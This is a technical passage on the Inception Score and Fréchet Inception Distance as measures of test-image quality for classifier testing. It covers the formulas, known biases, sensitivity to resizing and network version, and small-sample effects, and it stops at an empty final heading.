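The upper bound comes from rewriting the mean divergence with entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when $K$ classes share it equally. Barratt and Sharma show that

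$$\ln \text{IS} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(p(x_i)\big).$$

In the example with two cats and two dogs, this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The first term can be at most $\ln K$ and the second can't be less than 0, so the score is at most $K$. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes it lies between 1 and 1,000. (Barratt and Sharma found that the most commonly used code loaded a version of the network with 1,008 classes.)

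If the network is certain about every image and the images are spread evenly over ten classes, the score is 10. The score can thus be read as a rough count of the classes in the set, and it falls when the network is unsure or the images are spread unevenly over the classes.

### Labels, real images and copies

The formula uses neither the seed image nor its expected label. If a tool turned both cats in the example into clear dogs and both dogs into clear cats, none of the four images would match its expected label, but the score would still be 1.44.

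Nor does the formula contain any real images. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, note that real data enters only very indirectly. An earlier variant, the Mode Score, was meant to correct for this by bringing in $r$, the average list for the real training images. But as *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) points out, it equals the Inception Score:

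$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(p(x_i) \,\|\, r\big) - D(\bar p \,\|\, r) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(p(x_i) \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

Both divergences on the left contain the same term in $r$, so the subtraction removes it.

Copying real images gives an excellent Inception Score. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 and found that its images scored 6.49, while the training images scored 11.3. A tool that returned its seed images unchanged would therefore probably score very well, although it would test nothing new.

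In another experiment, with ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, Gulrajani and colleagues needed only 32 memorised training images to beat the score of a well-trained GAN, although they expected the GAN to make at least 100,000 visibly different pictures. The score depends on variety between classes much more than on variety within them. When Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models*, discarded four-fifths of the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images, the score only fell from 11.34 to 11.32.

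### Which classes the seeds cover

A tester who starts with seed images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes will usually get a higher score than one who starts only with dogs, even if both use the same tool. Their test suites differ in the first term of the entropy formula, which doesn't depend on how well the tool preserves images.

The problem can also arise when two tools start from the same seeds. Papers may report the score for only the failure-inducing inputs, and failures are seldom spread evenly over classes. If a classifier mainly confuses cats with dogs, a tool that finds this weakness efficiently will collect mostly images of cats and dogs, and its suite may score lower than that of a tool whose failures are spread over more classes.

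The Inception Score also depends on the dataset. Miyato and colleagues report a score of 11.24 for real images from CIFAR-10 and 26.08 for real images from STL-10, a more varied set of photographs. Their best GAN scored 8.22 on CIFAR-10 and 9.10 on STL-10. The STL-10 score is higher, but it is only 35% of the score for real images, compared with 73% for CIFAR-10. A tester should at least report the score of the unaltered seeds next to that of the test suite, with the same number of images from each class in both.

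### ImageNet classes for other tasks

Real CIFAR-10 images score more than 10, even though they belong to only ten classes. This is possible because the network sorts them into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which don't match CIFAR-10's.

Barratt and Sharma listed the ten ImageNet classes that received the most probability over the CIFAR-10 images. Some are sensible, such as airliner, container ship, moving van and Japanese spaniel, which correspond to CIFAR-10's airplane, ship, truck and dog. Others, such as milk can, threshing machine and fox squirrel, match nothing in CIFAR-10. "Sorrel" is a reasonable match for CIFAR-10's horse, because in ImageNet the word means a reddish-brown horse, but Barratt and Sharma explain it as a garden herb and count it as an oddity.

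One reason they give for the mismatch is that ImageNet has separate classes for several cat breeds, so the network splits its probability for a CIFAR-10 cat among them. The image then counts as unclear, although the combined probability of the cat classes may be high.

The researchers measured this uncertainty as the average entropy of the network's answers, here in bits. An entropy of $b$ bits is the uncertainty of a choice among $2^b$ equally likely classes.

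| Images | Average entropy | Equivalent to an even choice among |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.97 bits | 4 classes |
| CIFAR-10 training images | 4.66 bits | 25 classes |
| Random pixels | 6.51 bits | 91 classes |

The Inception Score of real CIFAR-10 images is closer to that of static than to that of ImageNet photographs. The score relies on the network being confident about good images, but it often isn't confident about CIFAR-10 images.

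The version of the network also affects the result. Barratt and Sharma scored the same images with three versions that classify ImageNet photographs about equally well:

| Version | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Score for 50,000 ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v2, TensorFlow | 75.6% | 11.24 | 63.0 |
| Inception v3, PyTorch | 77.2% | 9.74 | 63.7 |
| Inception v3, Keras | 77.7% | 10.85 | 65.9 |

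The version of the network that gives CIFAR-10 its highest score gives ImageNet its lowest. A difference of 1.5 points for identical images is large compared with the differences papers report between methods. In Miyato and colleagues' comparison, for example, the two best GANs of the standard design with the same training objective and length scored 7.40 and 7.42 on CIFAR-10. Scores are therefore not comparable between papers that used different versions of the network.

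The ImageNet scores in this table look too low. If every group of images covered all 1,000 classes evenly, the entropy of 1.97 bits per image would allow a score of about 255. The scores also varied by about 8 points between groups of 5,000 images, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for CIFAR-10. One possible explanation is that the photographs were still in class order, so each group contained only about 100 classes. In that case, shuffling them would have raised the score considerably.

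Barratt and Sharma conclude that the original score is suitable only for generators of ImageNet images, and that other tasks need a network trained on their own data. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) also recommends a separate classifier for each dataset. This clearly improves the score for GANs. In testing, it creates a new problem, because the images were chosen because they mislead a classifier for the same task, and a second classifier trained on the same data may make some of the same mistakes.

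### Handwritten digits

MNIST digits are an even worse fit for the Inception network than CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of things that ImageNet also contains, such as ships and dogs, but ImageNet has no classes for digits.

For images of digits, neither part of the score measures what it should. High confidence in some ImageNet class doesn't show that a digit is legible, and variety among the predicted classes may not reflect variety among the digits, since the network may respond to the thickness or slant of the strokes. Suppose the network gave nearly the same class probabilities to every clean digit. A perfect suite with all ten digits would score close to 1. If a tool then added a mesh of noise to half the images, and the network classified those as window screens, the score would rise.

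A classifier trained on digits would solve the problem of the missing classes. With ten classes, the score could be at most 10, and clean digits from a balanced suite would score close to that. But an illegible smudge that the classifier confidently labeled a 3 would still count as a good image.

Salimans and colleagues asked online workers to tell MNIST digits generated by their GAN from real ones. The workers were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, where guessing would give 50%.

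### High scores for meaningless images

The network's confidence affects the score even when its answer is wrong. In the cat and dog example, suppose a small change to the pixels raised each image's highest probability from 0.9 to 0.99, with two images still assigned to each class. The score would rise from 1.44 to 1.89, even if the images no longer showed an animal.

Barratt and Sharma started from random pixels and chose a target class for each image, cycling through all 1,000. They adjusted the pixels in 100 small steps, much as PGD does, to raise the Inception network's probability for that class. The resulting images still looked like noise but scored 986.10 out of a possible 1,000. When they started from images generated by a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the score was about 900, although the images looked no more natural than before. The best published scores at the time were around 10.

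Salimans and colleagues warned of this when they introduced the score. They recommended it only as a rough guide for models trained by some other criterion, because optimising it directly would produce images that merely fool the network. Barratt and Sharma add that choosing among models by their score also optimises it, but more slowly.

A test generator normally attacks the classifier under test, so it is unlikely to reach such values by accident. The risk is greater when that classifier is itself an Inception network, as it may be in tests on ImageNet. A confident prediction of the wrong class then both counts as a failure and raises the score.

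A better network would not remove the problem entirely. Barratt and Sharma give an example in which each "image" is a single number. The two classes are centred on −1 and +1 and overlap, and the classifier is the best possible. Real data from the overlapping region are ambiguous, so they lower the score. A generator that outputs only enormous positive and negative numbers, half of each, reaches the maximum score of 2. Numbers drawn evenly between −100 and 100 also score higher than the real data, although almost none of them resemble it. In general, exaggerated examples score higher than typical ones. This matters in testing because testers often want to try a classifier on borderline images, such as an untidy but real 4.

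### Agreement with human ratings

The original evidence for the Inception Score comes from small generated photographs. Salimans and colleagues showed online workers CIFAR-10 images, half of them real and half generated by their best GAN. The workers labeled 78.7% correctly. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so these images were somewhat harder to tell from real ones.

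The effect is modest for such a strict selection, and the workers may not have been ideal judges, since the researchers could sort the images with over 95% accuracy. Salimans and colleagues also compared sets of 50,000 images from several versions of their GAN. The score agreed with their own impression of quality, and real images scored highest.

Later results are consistent with this for large differences. Lucas and colleagues compared a GAN with a variational autoencoder, which tends to make blurry pictures. On CIFAR-10 the GAN scored 6.8 and the autoencoder 2.0, which matches the visible quality of their samples. Barratt and Sharma don't dispute that the score agrees with human judgment over much of its usual range, but Gulrajani and colleagues say only that it correlates "somewhat" with perceived quality.

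The workers judged whether a picture was real or generated, which is a question about naturalness. Nobody asked them to name the object, so the study provides no evidence about validity or label preservation. Generated pictures also have different flaws from test images. A weak GAN makes shapeless objects, and a classifier's failure to recognize them is a useful warning. A pixel attack starts from a good photograph and adds noise designed to mislead a network. Salimans and colleagues warned about this situation.

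### Use in 2025 and 2026

The score remained widely used for years after these criticisms. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) calls it a popular metric, and *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) calls it a standard one.

The Inception Score has a smaller role in some recent research on image generation. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (Saied and Fleuret, 2026) bases its main comparisons on the Fréchet Inception Distance, computed from 50,000 images per setting, and cites the paper that introduced the Inception Score only in an appendix. One paper can't establish how common this preference is, but it is understandable, since the Fréchet Inception Distance compares the generated images with real ones.

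## The Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of images differs from a set of real ones, using features from the Inception network. It is zero when the features have the same mean and covariance in both sets. Testers usually take a lower FID as a sign that their test images look more natural.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) to compare ways of training GANs. They objected that the Inception Score does not use the statistics of real images. FID is named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) explains that it descends from his 1957 work on distances between probability distributions, not from the distance between curves that also bears his name.

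### How to compute FID

1. Choose a reference set of real images.
2. Resize every image in the test suite and the reference set to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the Inception network.
3. Run the network on each image and record the 2,048 features from its last pooling layer.
4. For each set, average every feature over all the images. This gives a list of 2,048 means.
5. For each set, compute the covariance matrix, a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. The diagonal holds each feature's variance, which is the square of its spread (standard deviation). Every other entry shows how strongly two features rise and fall together.
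6. Put the means and covariances into the formula.

With $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ for the means and covariance matrix of the reference set, and $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ for those of the test suite, the formula is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_t \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left( \Sigma_r + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_t)^{1/2} \right)$$

The mean term, before the plus sign, is the squared L2 distance between the two lists of means, so it grows when the average image changes. In the covariance term, Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the exponent 1/2 means the matrix that gives $\Sigma_r \Sigma_t$ when multiplied by itself. The covariance term is zero if the two matrices are equal and positive if they differ.

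FID has no upper limit. Strictly speaking, the formula gives the square of a distance, but papers report the result without taking the root.

Two distributions are identical only if every function of the features has the same average under both. For practical reasons, Heusel and colleagues compared only means and covariances. They assumed that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, because it has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance and so adds the fewest further assumptions.

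### An example with one feature, and one with two

With a single feature, the covariance matrix is just the variance, and the formula simplifies to

$$(\mu_r - \mu_t)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_t)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and spread 1 in the real images, and mean 0.5 and spread 1.5 in the test suite. The mean term is 0.5² = 0.25, the spread term is also 0.5² = 0.25, and the distance is 0.5.

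Another way to get this result is to calculate how far the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The average squared movement is smallest when each value $x$ moves to $0.5 + 1.5x$. A value of 1 then moves by 1, a value of 0 moves by 0.5, and a value of −1 stays where it is. The average squared movement over the whole distribution is 0.5.

With two features, the covariance term also reflects how they vary together. Suppose one feature responds to fur and the other to whiskers, and their correlation is 0.8 in the real images. In the test suite, each feature has the same mean and spread as in the real images, but the correlation is 0. This difference in correlation alone gives a distance of 0.42. FID can therefore increase when fur appears without whiskers, even if the suite contains the right amount of both.

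### Choosing the reference set

Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with a reference set of all the training images. That makes sense for a GAN, which is trained to imitate those images. A tester could use the classifier's training data, its test split or the seeds as the reference set.

The training data is usually the largest of these reference sets, and using it follows the practice in image generation research. The test split contains real images the classifier was not trained on, but it is smaller, with 10,000 images for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Using the seed images comes closest to isolating what the tool changed, but this set is often small too.

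As with the Inception Score, the mix of classes affects FID. If a tester starts with only dog images and uses all ten CIFAR-10 classes as the reference, FID will be high even before the tool alters the images. The tester can remove most of this effect by using a reference set with the same number of images per class as the test suite.

Like the Inception Score, FID rewards copying. If the reference set consists of the seeds, a tool that returns them unchanged gets an FID of zero, the best possible score. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) note that distances of this kind can't detect copying. They found that most of the CIFAR-10 generative models they studied reproduced some training images exactly. A test generator built on such a model could get a better FID against the training data partly because some of its images are copies.

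### Choosing the layer and the version of the network

The distance is usually computed from the features of the last pooling layer. The next step produces the raw class scores, each a weighted sum of the 2,048 features plus a constant. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, computed the distance from both layers at successive points in a GAN's training and found that the two values were almost perfectly correlated. Features from a much earlier layer describe simpler patterns, such as edges, and give distances on a different scale.

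FID also depends on the version of the Inception network, as the Inception Score does. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same GAN with the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions. On FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs, its FID was 5.30 with the TensorFlow version and 3.69 with the PyTorch version. On cat photographs, it was 8.25 and 6.64. Repeating the calculation with other random images changed these values by only about 0.05.

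### Resizing and compression

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, studied how images are resized before they reach the network. When a program shrinks an image, each new pixel should be an average of all the old pixels it replaces. Some common resizing functions average only a few of them, however much they shrink the image. This turns fine detail such as hair into jagged noise, called aliasing.

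The researchers shrank face photographs from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 299 by 299 in five ways. Their reference was a set of real photographs shrunk with the bicubic method of PIL, a Python image library that averages pixels properly. They compared it with the same photographs shrunk in other ways, and with images from the GAN StyleGAN2.

| Method of shrinking | FID of the same real photographs | FID of the GAN's images |
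|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| Keeping single pixels without averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 |

The real photographs in the last three rows have a worse FID than the GAN's images in the first row, only because of the resizing. This can happen by accident if one group publishes the means and covariances of a reference set and another group resizes its own images with a different library.

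Using the same method for both sets avoids the mismatch, but the choice of method still affects the score. The GAN scored 2.98 with proper averaging on both sets and 2.68 without averaging. The cruder method gave the better score, probably because it destroyed some of the detail that distinguished the two sets.

File formats also affect FID. Parmar and colleagues saved real faces as JPEG files at quality 75, the default in PIL, and compared them with uncompressed copies. The FID between the two sets was about 21, although they look the same to people. For a GAN trained on JPEG photographs of churches, compressing the generated images lowered FID from 4.00 to 3.48. In another experiment, the resizing function determined which of several versions of a model had the best FID.

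MNIST and CIFAR-10 images have the opposite problem, because the tester has to enlarge them. Each pixel of a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image becomes a patch of about 9 by 9 pixels, and each pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a patch of about 11 by 11. Repeating pixels produces visible squares, and interpolating between them produces a blur. Neither looks like the sharp photographs the network learned its features from.

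Parmar and colleagues mainly studied shrinking images and did not compare ways of enlarging small ones. They found that JPEG compression raised FID more for 256-pixel images than for 512-pixel ones, because the compression traces survived the resizing. Pixel noise from a test generator would probably survive enlargement too, because enlarging turns a single changed pixel, too small to notice in the original, into a patch large enough to look like part of the picture. A tester should therefore use the same enlargement method for both sets of images and state it.

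### Different images with the same means and covariances

The remaining problems would persist even if the tester had unlimited images. One is that FID compares only means and covariances.

Suppose a feature is −1 for half of the real images and +1 for the other half. In the test suite, it is 0 for three-quarters of the images, −2 for one eighth and +2 for one eighth. Both sets have mean 0 and spread 1, so the distance is zero, although the two sets have no value in common. If −1 meant cat and +1 meant dog, most of the test images would lie halfway between cat and dog.

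An exact match of this kind is unlikely across 2,048 features, but the Gaussian assumption is often wrong. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) notes that the features of both real and generated images are often skewed or form several clusters. The features of a dataset with ten distinct classes would probably form clusters.

The formula gives the smallest squared distance possible between any two distributions with the given means and covariances, so it can underestimate the true squared distance but not overestimate it. With unlimited images, a large FID therefore always reflects a real difference in the features, but a small FID doesn't guarantee that the features match.

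### Features learned from ImageNet

Because the Inception network learned its features by classifying ImageNet photographs, it had no reason to keep information that doesn't help with that task.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested which parts of an image influence FID. FID isn't defined for a single image, so they computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and traced how its regions affected the score. For portraits, the most influential regions were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and the regions matched whatever ImageNet class the Inception network had assigned, such as seat belt, bow tie or mortarboard. For cats, which ImageNet does cover, the influential regions were more often on the animal.

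They then tried to lower FID without improving any images. For most datasets, they generated 250,000 images and gave each a weight, which a program adjusted to make FID as low as possible. They drew 50,000 images using these weights, sometimes drawing the same image more than once. As a check, they also computed the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, without ImageNet's labels.

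| Images | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The selected images looked no better, even though researchers would normally treat a 60% reduction in FID as a major breakthrough. Obvious flaws were about equally common in images with high and low weights. The CLIP results are consistent with a slight improvement, but not with one close to what the FID reduction suggests.

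This was a deliberate attack on the score, so it shows how far FID can move without a visible change. An ordinary comparison would rarely produce such an extreme case. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also found a milder, unintended case. A GAN whose training relied on an ImageNet network had about the same FID on portraits as StyleGAN2, although its faces were more distorted. People in an earlier study had preferred StyleGAN2, which also scored better on the CLIP-based distance.

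Test generators also select images, keeping those that the classifier gets wrong. If this selection changes the mix of seat belts and bow ties, FID can rise or fall even though the images look just as natural. Handwritten digits belong to no ImageNet class, so their FID presumably depends entirely on accidental resemblances to those classes.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which details the features ignore. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* argues that training for recognition makes features insensitive to changes in texture and sharpness, which people notice. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite evidence that ImageNet classifiers depend on texture more than on shape. Both could be partly right, since only textures that help identify a class are useful to the network. Either way, a tester can't assume that two equally visible flaws will affect FID equally.

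### Quality and variety in one number

FID rises when images become worse and also when they become less varied. In the one-feature case, take a reference set with mean 0 and spread 1:

| Test suite | Mean | Spread | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images slightly off | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Typical images, little variety | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Typical on average, too much variation | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

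These suites get the same score despite having different faults. *CADMA* (2026) likewise objects that when one model has a better FID than another, the reader can't tell whether the difference comes from image quality, variety or both.

Stein and colleagues, for example, tested an image generator with and without a setting that makes it follow the requested class more strictly. With the setting on, people more often mistook its images for real ones, but the images within each class were less varied. A Fréchet distance computed with newer features ranked the strict version below the other.

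A tester who cares whether each image is a fair test might prefer the stricter version. A small set of convincing images is still useful for finding failures, but it can get a worse FID than a varied set of less convincing ones.

### Nonsensical images in a good average

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 images in a test suite match the real ones, with mean 0 and spread 1 on some feature. The other ten are nonsense, with values around 5. The suite has a mean of 0.05 and a spread of 1.12, and its Fréchet distance from the real images is only 0.016. A suite that matched the real images except for a shift of about an eighth of the spread in every image's value would have the same distance.

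Ten nonsensical images in a thousand may not matter to someone who uses the images to train another model. They matter more to a tester, who counts failures, because the classifier is likely to fail on them. If it fails on all ten and on 30 of the good images, a quarter of the reported failures are worthless, even though the suite's FID is close to perfect.

Scoring the 40 failures separately would help. If the 30 good ones among them are typical of the real images, the distance rises from 0.016 to about 3.5. But 40 images are far too few for a reliable FID.

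Like the Inception Score, FID uses no labels, so it doesn't penalise a well-formed image for having changed class.

### Disagreement with human raters

Stein and colleagues compared FID with human judgement. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 generative models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, portraits or bedrooms. In each trial, a participant saw one image, generated or from the training data, and decided whether it was real. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers. The researchers scored each model by how often participants were wrong, so a higher error rate means more realistic images.

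Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and did about as well as GANs on the portraits. Yet FID often ranked GANs ahead of diffusion models. Outside CIFAR-10, no common measure based on the Inception network correlated strongly with human error rates.

Each dataset had only 8 to 13 models, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.55 to 0.7 to be statistically significant, and a moderate one could have gone undetected. But when Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet formula and replaced the Inception features with those of DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images, the distance largely matched human judgments of the same models. This suggests that the features were a bigger problem than the formula. The researchers also checked whether FID favored GANs because their images were more varied, and found that variety did not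 explain the disagreement with human judgments.

Some test generators use GANs and others use diffusion models. FID could favour a GAN-based tool even if people find the images from a diffusion-based tool more realistic.

FID did agree with people on CIFAR-10, one of the datasets that testers use most. However, the CIFAR-10 models ranged from older designs with poor images to recent diffusion models, and large differences in quality are easier to rank. As in the original study of the Inception Score, the participants judged only naturalness, not validity or label preservation.

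### Proposed replacements

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) proposes a measure called CMMD. According to *TRIG* (2026), CMMD uses CLIP features in place of Inception features and maximum mean discrepancy in place of the Fréchet distance. Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets, and doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* summarises the argument for such a change: FID can contradict human judgement, miss gradual improvements and give inconsistent results for different numbers of images, and Inception features are poorly suited to the images that current text-to-image models produce.

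CMMD is still a single number that mixes quality with variety, as *CADMA* points out. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* adds that maximum mean discrepancy depends heavily on a setting that determines how close two images must be to count as similar. With a poor setting, the measure needs many more images to detect a difference. The same paper argues that CLIP and DINO features have the same weakness as Inception features, because all three networks condense each image into one overall description and favour its content over its appearance.

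*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that the best image generators now appear to surpass real validation images when judged by FID alone, even though their pictures are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. The paper proposes computing the Fréchet distance with six networks, including Inception, CLIP and DINOv2, then putting the results on a common scale and averaging them. This makes it harder for a model to score well by matching the quirks of one network. The new measure still compares only means and covariances, and the paper says it should not replace human evaluation.

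For digits, a metric without a pretrained network may be more attractive. *APEX* (2026) describes one from 2025, the Fréchet Wavelet Distance, which replaces the network's features with wavelet coefficients. These numbers describe an image's detail at several scales, and computing them requires no ImageNet classes. The metric still relies on the Gaussian assumption, and wavelet coefficients don't show whether a stroke pattern is a readable digit.

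Changing the features also means that new distances can't be compared with old ones. For the same GAN portraits, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues obtained a distance of 5.30 with Inception features, 2.76 with CLIP and 1.42 with a third network. These values are on different scales, so a lower one doesn't mean the images are better.

### Reasons to keep using FID

FID responds to obvious damage. Heusel and colleagues damaged celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset in six ways, each in increasing steps. They added two kinds of noise, blurred the images, swirled them, covered parts of them with black rectangles, and replaced a share of the portraits with ImageNet pictures. FID rose with every step in all six cases, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction.

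They describe FID as consistent with human judgement, but this experiment measured the amount of damage and collected no human ratings. The damage was also heavy. The weakest noise mixed 25% random values into each image, while an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by about 3% of its range. The smallest share of foreign pictures was also 25%, so the experiment gives little evidence of how FID responds to ten nonsensical images in a thousand.

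The other main argument is practical. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) defends such measures as a reproducible baseline when large human studies are impractical, though it also lists many of the criticisms above. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still calls FID a standard tool. FID scores in a new paper can be compared with those from years of earlier work if the network version, resizing method, reference set and number of images are the same.

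Kynkäänniemi and colleagues criticize FID but consider it useful for some comparisons. They say that very high values are a fairly reliable sign of failed training, and that a lower FID after small adjustments to one model usually means better images. They base part of this advice on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 models. They trust FID less when two models differ in design or training, because one may reproduce irrelevant ImageNet features better than the other.

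This suggests that FID is better suited to comparing two settings of the same test generator than two generators built on different models. Even then, another measure might favour a different setting. When Saied and Fleuret tuned an image generator, the best value of the setting they studied depended partly on which image metric they used.

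## What happens to both scores when the test suite is small

Researchers who evaluate image generators usually compute FID from 10,000 or 50,000 generated images, but testers seldom have that many. Harel-Canada and colleagues scored suites of 100 images. BayesWarp, a test input generator, started from 100 seeds, and other testers start from 1,000. A tester who scores only the inputs that cause failures has even fewer images.

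A score from a few images is noisy, so another set from the same source would give a different value. Averaging over many sets removes this noise, but not the bias that small sets cause in both Inception-based scores. FID comes out too high on average and the Inception Score too low, so both make the images look worse than they are.

If the test images come from the same distribution as the real ones, the true FID is zero. An estimate can't fall below zero and is positive whenever the two samples differ, so it is too high on average. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, measured this effect on real photographs by comparing samples from the CIFAR-10 training and test sets. With 10,000 images in each sample, FID was still about 8.1, close to the 8.26 that Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, report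 for 50,000 images from a strong GAN trained on CIFAR-10.

### Why 100 images are too few for FID

FID compares covariance matrices of 2,048 features, which describe how each set of images varies across 2,048 dimensions. Two images vary only along a line, three vary at most within a plane, and 100 vary in at most 99 independent directions. A suite of 100 images therefore has no variance in at least 1,949 directions, whatever the images show, and FID counts this as a difference from the reference set.

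The mean term also has a bias. Take two independent samples of $N$ and $M$ images from the same distribution. For one feature with variance $\sigma^2$, the first sample's average has variance $\sigma^2/N$ and the second's has $\sigma^2/M$. The difference between the averages is zero on average, so its expected square equals its variance, $\sigma^2/N + \sigma^2/M$. Adding this up over all features gives

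$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\mu_N - \hat\mu_M \rVert_2^2 = \text{Tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{M}\right),$$

where the hats mark averages computed from samples and $\Sigma$ is the true covariance matrix.

An idealised case shows how large the two parts are. Suppose the 2,048 features are Gaussian and uncorrelated, each with variance $s^2$, and the tester knows the reference's mean and covariance exactly. The test images come from the same distribution, so they are perfect and the true FID is zero. The covariance term then simplifies to

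$$\sum_{i=1}^{2048} \left(s - \sqrt{\lambda_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the suite's variance along its $i$-th direction (an eigenvalue of its covariance matrix). With 100 images:

1. The 1,949 directions without variance contribute $s^2$ each, or 1,949 $s^2$.
2. The suite's total variance is still about 2,048 $s^2$, because the usual estimate of total variance is unbiased. All of it lies in 99 directions, at about 20.7 $s^2$ each. The spread in those directions is about 4.5 $s$ where it should be $s$, which adds roughly 1,250 $s^2$ in total.
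3. The mean term adds 2,048 $s^2$/100, or about 20 $s^2$.

The perfect suite therefore scores about 3,220 $s^2$. With 10,000 images, it scores about 108 $s^2$, of which the mean term contributes 0.2 $s^2$. A first-order approximation from *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* gives 105 $s^2$. At both suite sizes, nearly all the bias comes from the covariance term.

Real Inception features are correlated, and some vary much more than others, so these figures don't predict the FID of an actual suite. If the same total variance were spread equally over only 100 directions, the bias at 10,000 images would be about 5 $s^2$. A tester can't look up the correction in a table, because the correction depends on the covariance of the images.

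### Equal numbers of images can still give the wrong order

Scoring every tool on the same number of images is a common precaution, but it isn't enough because the bias differs between tools.

Suppose a second tool gets the average image right but produces too little variety, so that each feature has half the proper spread. Its true distance from the reference is 2,048 × 0.5² $s^2$, or 512 $s^2$. The expected scores in the idealised case are:

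| Images in the suite | Perfect images | Images with half the proper spread |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,220 $s^2$ | 2,120 $s^2$ |
| 1,000 | 1,420 $s^2$ | 1,220 $s^2$ |
| 10,000 | 108 $s^2$ | 566 $s^2$ |
| 50,000 | 21 $s^2$ | 523 $s^2$ |
| unlimited | 0 | 512 $s^2$ |

With 100 or 1,000 images, the worse tool gets the better (lower) FID. A small sample exaggerates the spread of features in the few directions it covers, and making the images less varied offsets this. Even 100 copies of a single image with exactly average features would score 2,048 $s^2$, well below the 3,220 $s^2$ of 100 perfect, varied images.

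Bińkowski and colleagues prove that the worse of two models can get a better expected Fréchet Inception Distance when the sample is finite. This can happen even with one Gaussian feature, where a slightly too narrow distribution gets a better expected score than the reference distribution itself. Their more realistic example has 2,048 features that are never negative, as in the Inception network. The true distances of two artificial models were 1,123.0 and 1,114.8, so the second was better. With 50,000 samples from each, the estimates averaged 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and the first model looked better in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples, the order was right in all 100 trials.

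At 50,000 samples, the standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.5, but the values were wrong by 11 and 21 points. A researcher who repeated the measurement would probably trust such stable values.

Chong and Forsyth looked for the same effect in trained image generators. They plotted FID against $1/N$ and got nearly straight lines, so the bias is close to $K/N$ for some constant $K$. The slopes differed a great deal between generators. Most of these were trained on different datasets, so a more informative comparison is between two GANs of identical design that the researchers trained separately. Which of the two had the lower FID depended on the sample size. Chong and Forsyth conclude that nobody should compare generators by FID or Inception Score at a fixed number of images.

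That advice may be too strict when the differences are large. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) compared generators of chest X-rays within narrow patient groups, using Fréchet distances with features from a network trained on medical images. The rarest groups had only 47 to 92 training images. After the researchers adjusted the distances for their estimated bias, the same generator had the lowest distance in 41 of 42 groups. But the best generator's distance within a group was typically about 15% below a rival's, and the researchers could not distinguish between the methods in the groups with the fewest images.

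### Why the Inception Score comes out too low

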